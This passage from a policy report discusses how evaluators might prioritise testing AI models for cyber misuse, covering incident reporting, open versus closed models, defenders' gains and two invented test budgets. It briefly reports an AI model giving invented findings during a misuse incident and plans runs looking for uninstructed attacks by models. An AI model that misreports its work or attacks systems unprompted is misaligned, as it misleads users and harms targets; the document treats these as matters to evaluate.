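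Incident reports can help evaluators choose what to simulate. The Center for AI Policy asked NIST to encourage reports of security incidents as well as confirmed misuse, and the Center for Data Innovation wanted a way to report misuse after a model's release. Schuett and colleagues would also include near-misses, which the American agencies' October 2026 guidance now covers. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed that developers also study the misuse they failed to detect.

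In a 2024 comment, CDT and Data & Society objected that NIST had left out bias, discrimination and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as true). Hallucination does affect cyber misuse. In GTG-1002, Claude slowed the spies down by reporting invented findings. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) asks for threat profiles to include data breaches and "bias injection", in which an attacker deliberately distorts a model's outputs. For example, an attack on models used in finance could destabilise markets. These risks are serious, but many are attacks on AI models, so testing whether a model can help someone break into a hospital would do little to measure them.

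### The strongest model, or the strongest without safeguards

Testing the strongest closed model first gives evaluators the earliest warning of what open models may be able to do, probably within months if open models keep trailing closed ones by the current lag. One reason to test open models first is that criminals are limited to what they can use today, so an open model's weaker skills may do more harm than a closed model's stronger ones.

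Evaluators can't examine every model. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues estimated that at least 180 publicly released models met the size requirement in President Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. They proposed that developers whose models took over 10²⁶ computing operations to train should prepare more threat profiles, in more detail, than other developers. They called training compute a good but imperfect guide to capability. A compute threshold saves evaluators work, but a small model built for hacking could fall below it.

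Commenters on NIST's first draft were especially divided over open models. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2024) accused NIST of ignoring the benefits of openness and recommending safeguards that open developers can't apply, such as restoring an earlier version of a model after misuse. He preferred the approach of another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which weighs an open model's extra risks and benefits against those of closed models and other technology. He wanted separate guidance for open and closed models.

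Others made related requests:

- SIIA wanted NIST to take account of marginal risk and of degrees of openness.
- The Center for Data Innovation wanted guidelines suited to each type of model.
- The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, wanted NIST either to cover everyone who builds on a model or to keep to risks that only model developers are well placed to reduce.
- The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) called the draft's approach to assessing risk overly restrictive and warned of harm to open-source development.

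By contrast, MIRI wanted developers of powerful models to favour access through their own service, which they can withdraw if the model proves more capable than they thought. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that open models help researchers and outside reviewers, and spread control over AI more widely. But they wanted developers to consider alternatives, assess risks more thoroughly before an open release, and not openly release a model more capable than all existing ones.

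That last rule would restrict very little while the best closed models stay ahead of open ones. Kimi K3 could pass it because stronger closed models already existed. But for a criminal who couldn't get past those models' safeguards, the closest substitute was GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 scored a third higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. A test of marginal risk should therefore compare an open model with the models attackers can actually use.

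Evaluators still have reason to test closed models early. They have the best chance of warning defenders if they measure a new skill in a closed model, then check each new open model for it.

### How much should defenders' gains count?

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy suggested giving software developers in critical fields early access to AI models so that they can find and fix flaws. Jung also wanted NIST to weigh benefits against risks. If evaluators ranked scenarios by the harm that remained after defenders used the same model, the order could change.

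| Scenario (invented figures) | Added harm per year | Harm that defenders prevent with the same model | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in widely used software | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Deception of staff | $150 million | $10 million | $140 million |

If defensive gains are counted, deception becomes the top priority for testing. There is some reason to expect this, because a software maker can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but no update stops every employee from believing a false story. Still, CITP suggested that social media companies could find bots with tools that detect AI-written text, though skilled attackers could avoid this by using open models.

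A short head start limits how much defenders gain. The U.S. AI Safety Institute supports giving them a head start but warns that organisations are slow to adopt new tools and install updates, and that many old systems can no longer be updated. Suppose software makers fix the flaws immediately, 15% of organisations run systems that can't be updated, and every two months half of the other organisations still exposed install the fix. About 75% of organisations would still be exposed after the American framework's maximum of 30 days, and about 36% after four months.

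The people who benefit may also differ from the people who suffer. A large bank can use a new model to search its own software for flaws, while a small clinic may not know that it needs an update. Subtracting the bank's gain from the clinic's loss would hide the harm to the clinic.

Evaluators also need to measure a dangerous skill to tell how long a head start defenders should get. They would not have that information if they skipped the test for unknown flaws because defenders will benefit from the skill too. Defensive gains are therefore a better reason to change how a developer releases a model than to leave a scenario untested. They are also a reason to add a test, such as timing how quickly a software maker with the model can repair the flaws it finds.

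### One budget, two test suites

Suppose a government institute has $3 million for a year of testing. Computing is a small part of the cost, since even 1,000 attempts at $85 each would come to $85,000. Staff time and realistic targets such as Zero Energy cost much more. The table uses invented prices to compare two test suites, one that puts common crimes first and one that puts rare disasters first.

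| Test | Cost | Common crimes first | Rare disasters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run existing puzzles and cyber ranges on new models | $0.1 million | Yes | Yes |
| Build a company network with human defenders | $0.9 million | Yes | No |
| Run a trial with 300 novices, with and without an AI agent | $1.2 million | Yes | No |
| Run a deception experiment with 1,400 office workers | $0.4 million | Yes | No |
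| Study insurance claims and police reports | $0.4 million | Yes | No |
| Search for unknown flaws in widely used software, with experts checking the results | $1.2 million | No | Yes |
| Build a range with industrial equipment | $1.2 million | No | Yes |
| Ask an expert panel about worms and attacks on infrastructure | $0.3 million | No | Yes |
| Make 300 runs to look for uninstructed attacks | $0.2 million | No | Yes |
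| **Total** | | **$3.0 million** | **$3.0 million** |

The two suites have only the cheapest test in common, so they could lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model is excellent at finding unknown flaws but sets off alarms whenever it moves through a network. It would look fairly safe in the first suite, because the human defenders would keep stopping it, but the second suite would identify it as a possible source of worms. A model that was excellent at deception but mediocre at hacking would worry the first institute and might look harmless to the second.

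A mixed suite of tests could cover more of the danger. The existing tests, the defended network and the search for unknown flaws cost $2.2 million together, and adding the deception experiment and the expert panel would bring the total to $2.9 million. The defended network is useful under both priorities, since an attacker may have to cross an ordinary office network to reach industrial equipment. The institute would give up the novice trial and the industrial range, so it would learn little about whether beginners can complete a crime or whether a model can damage a power station.
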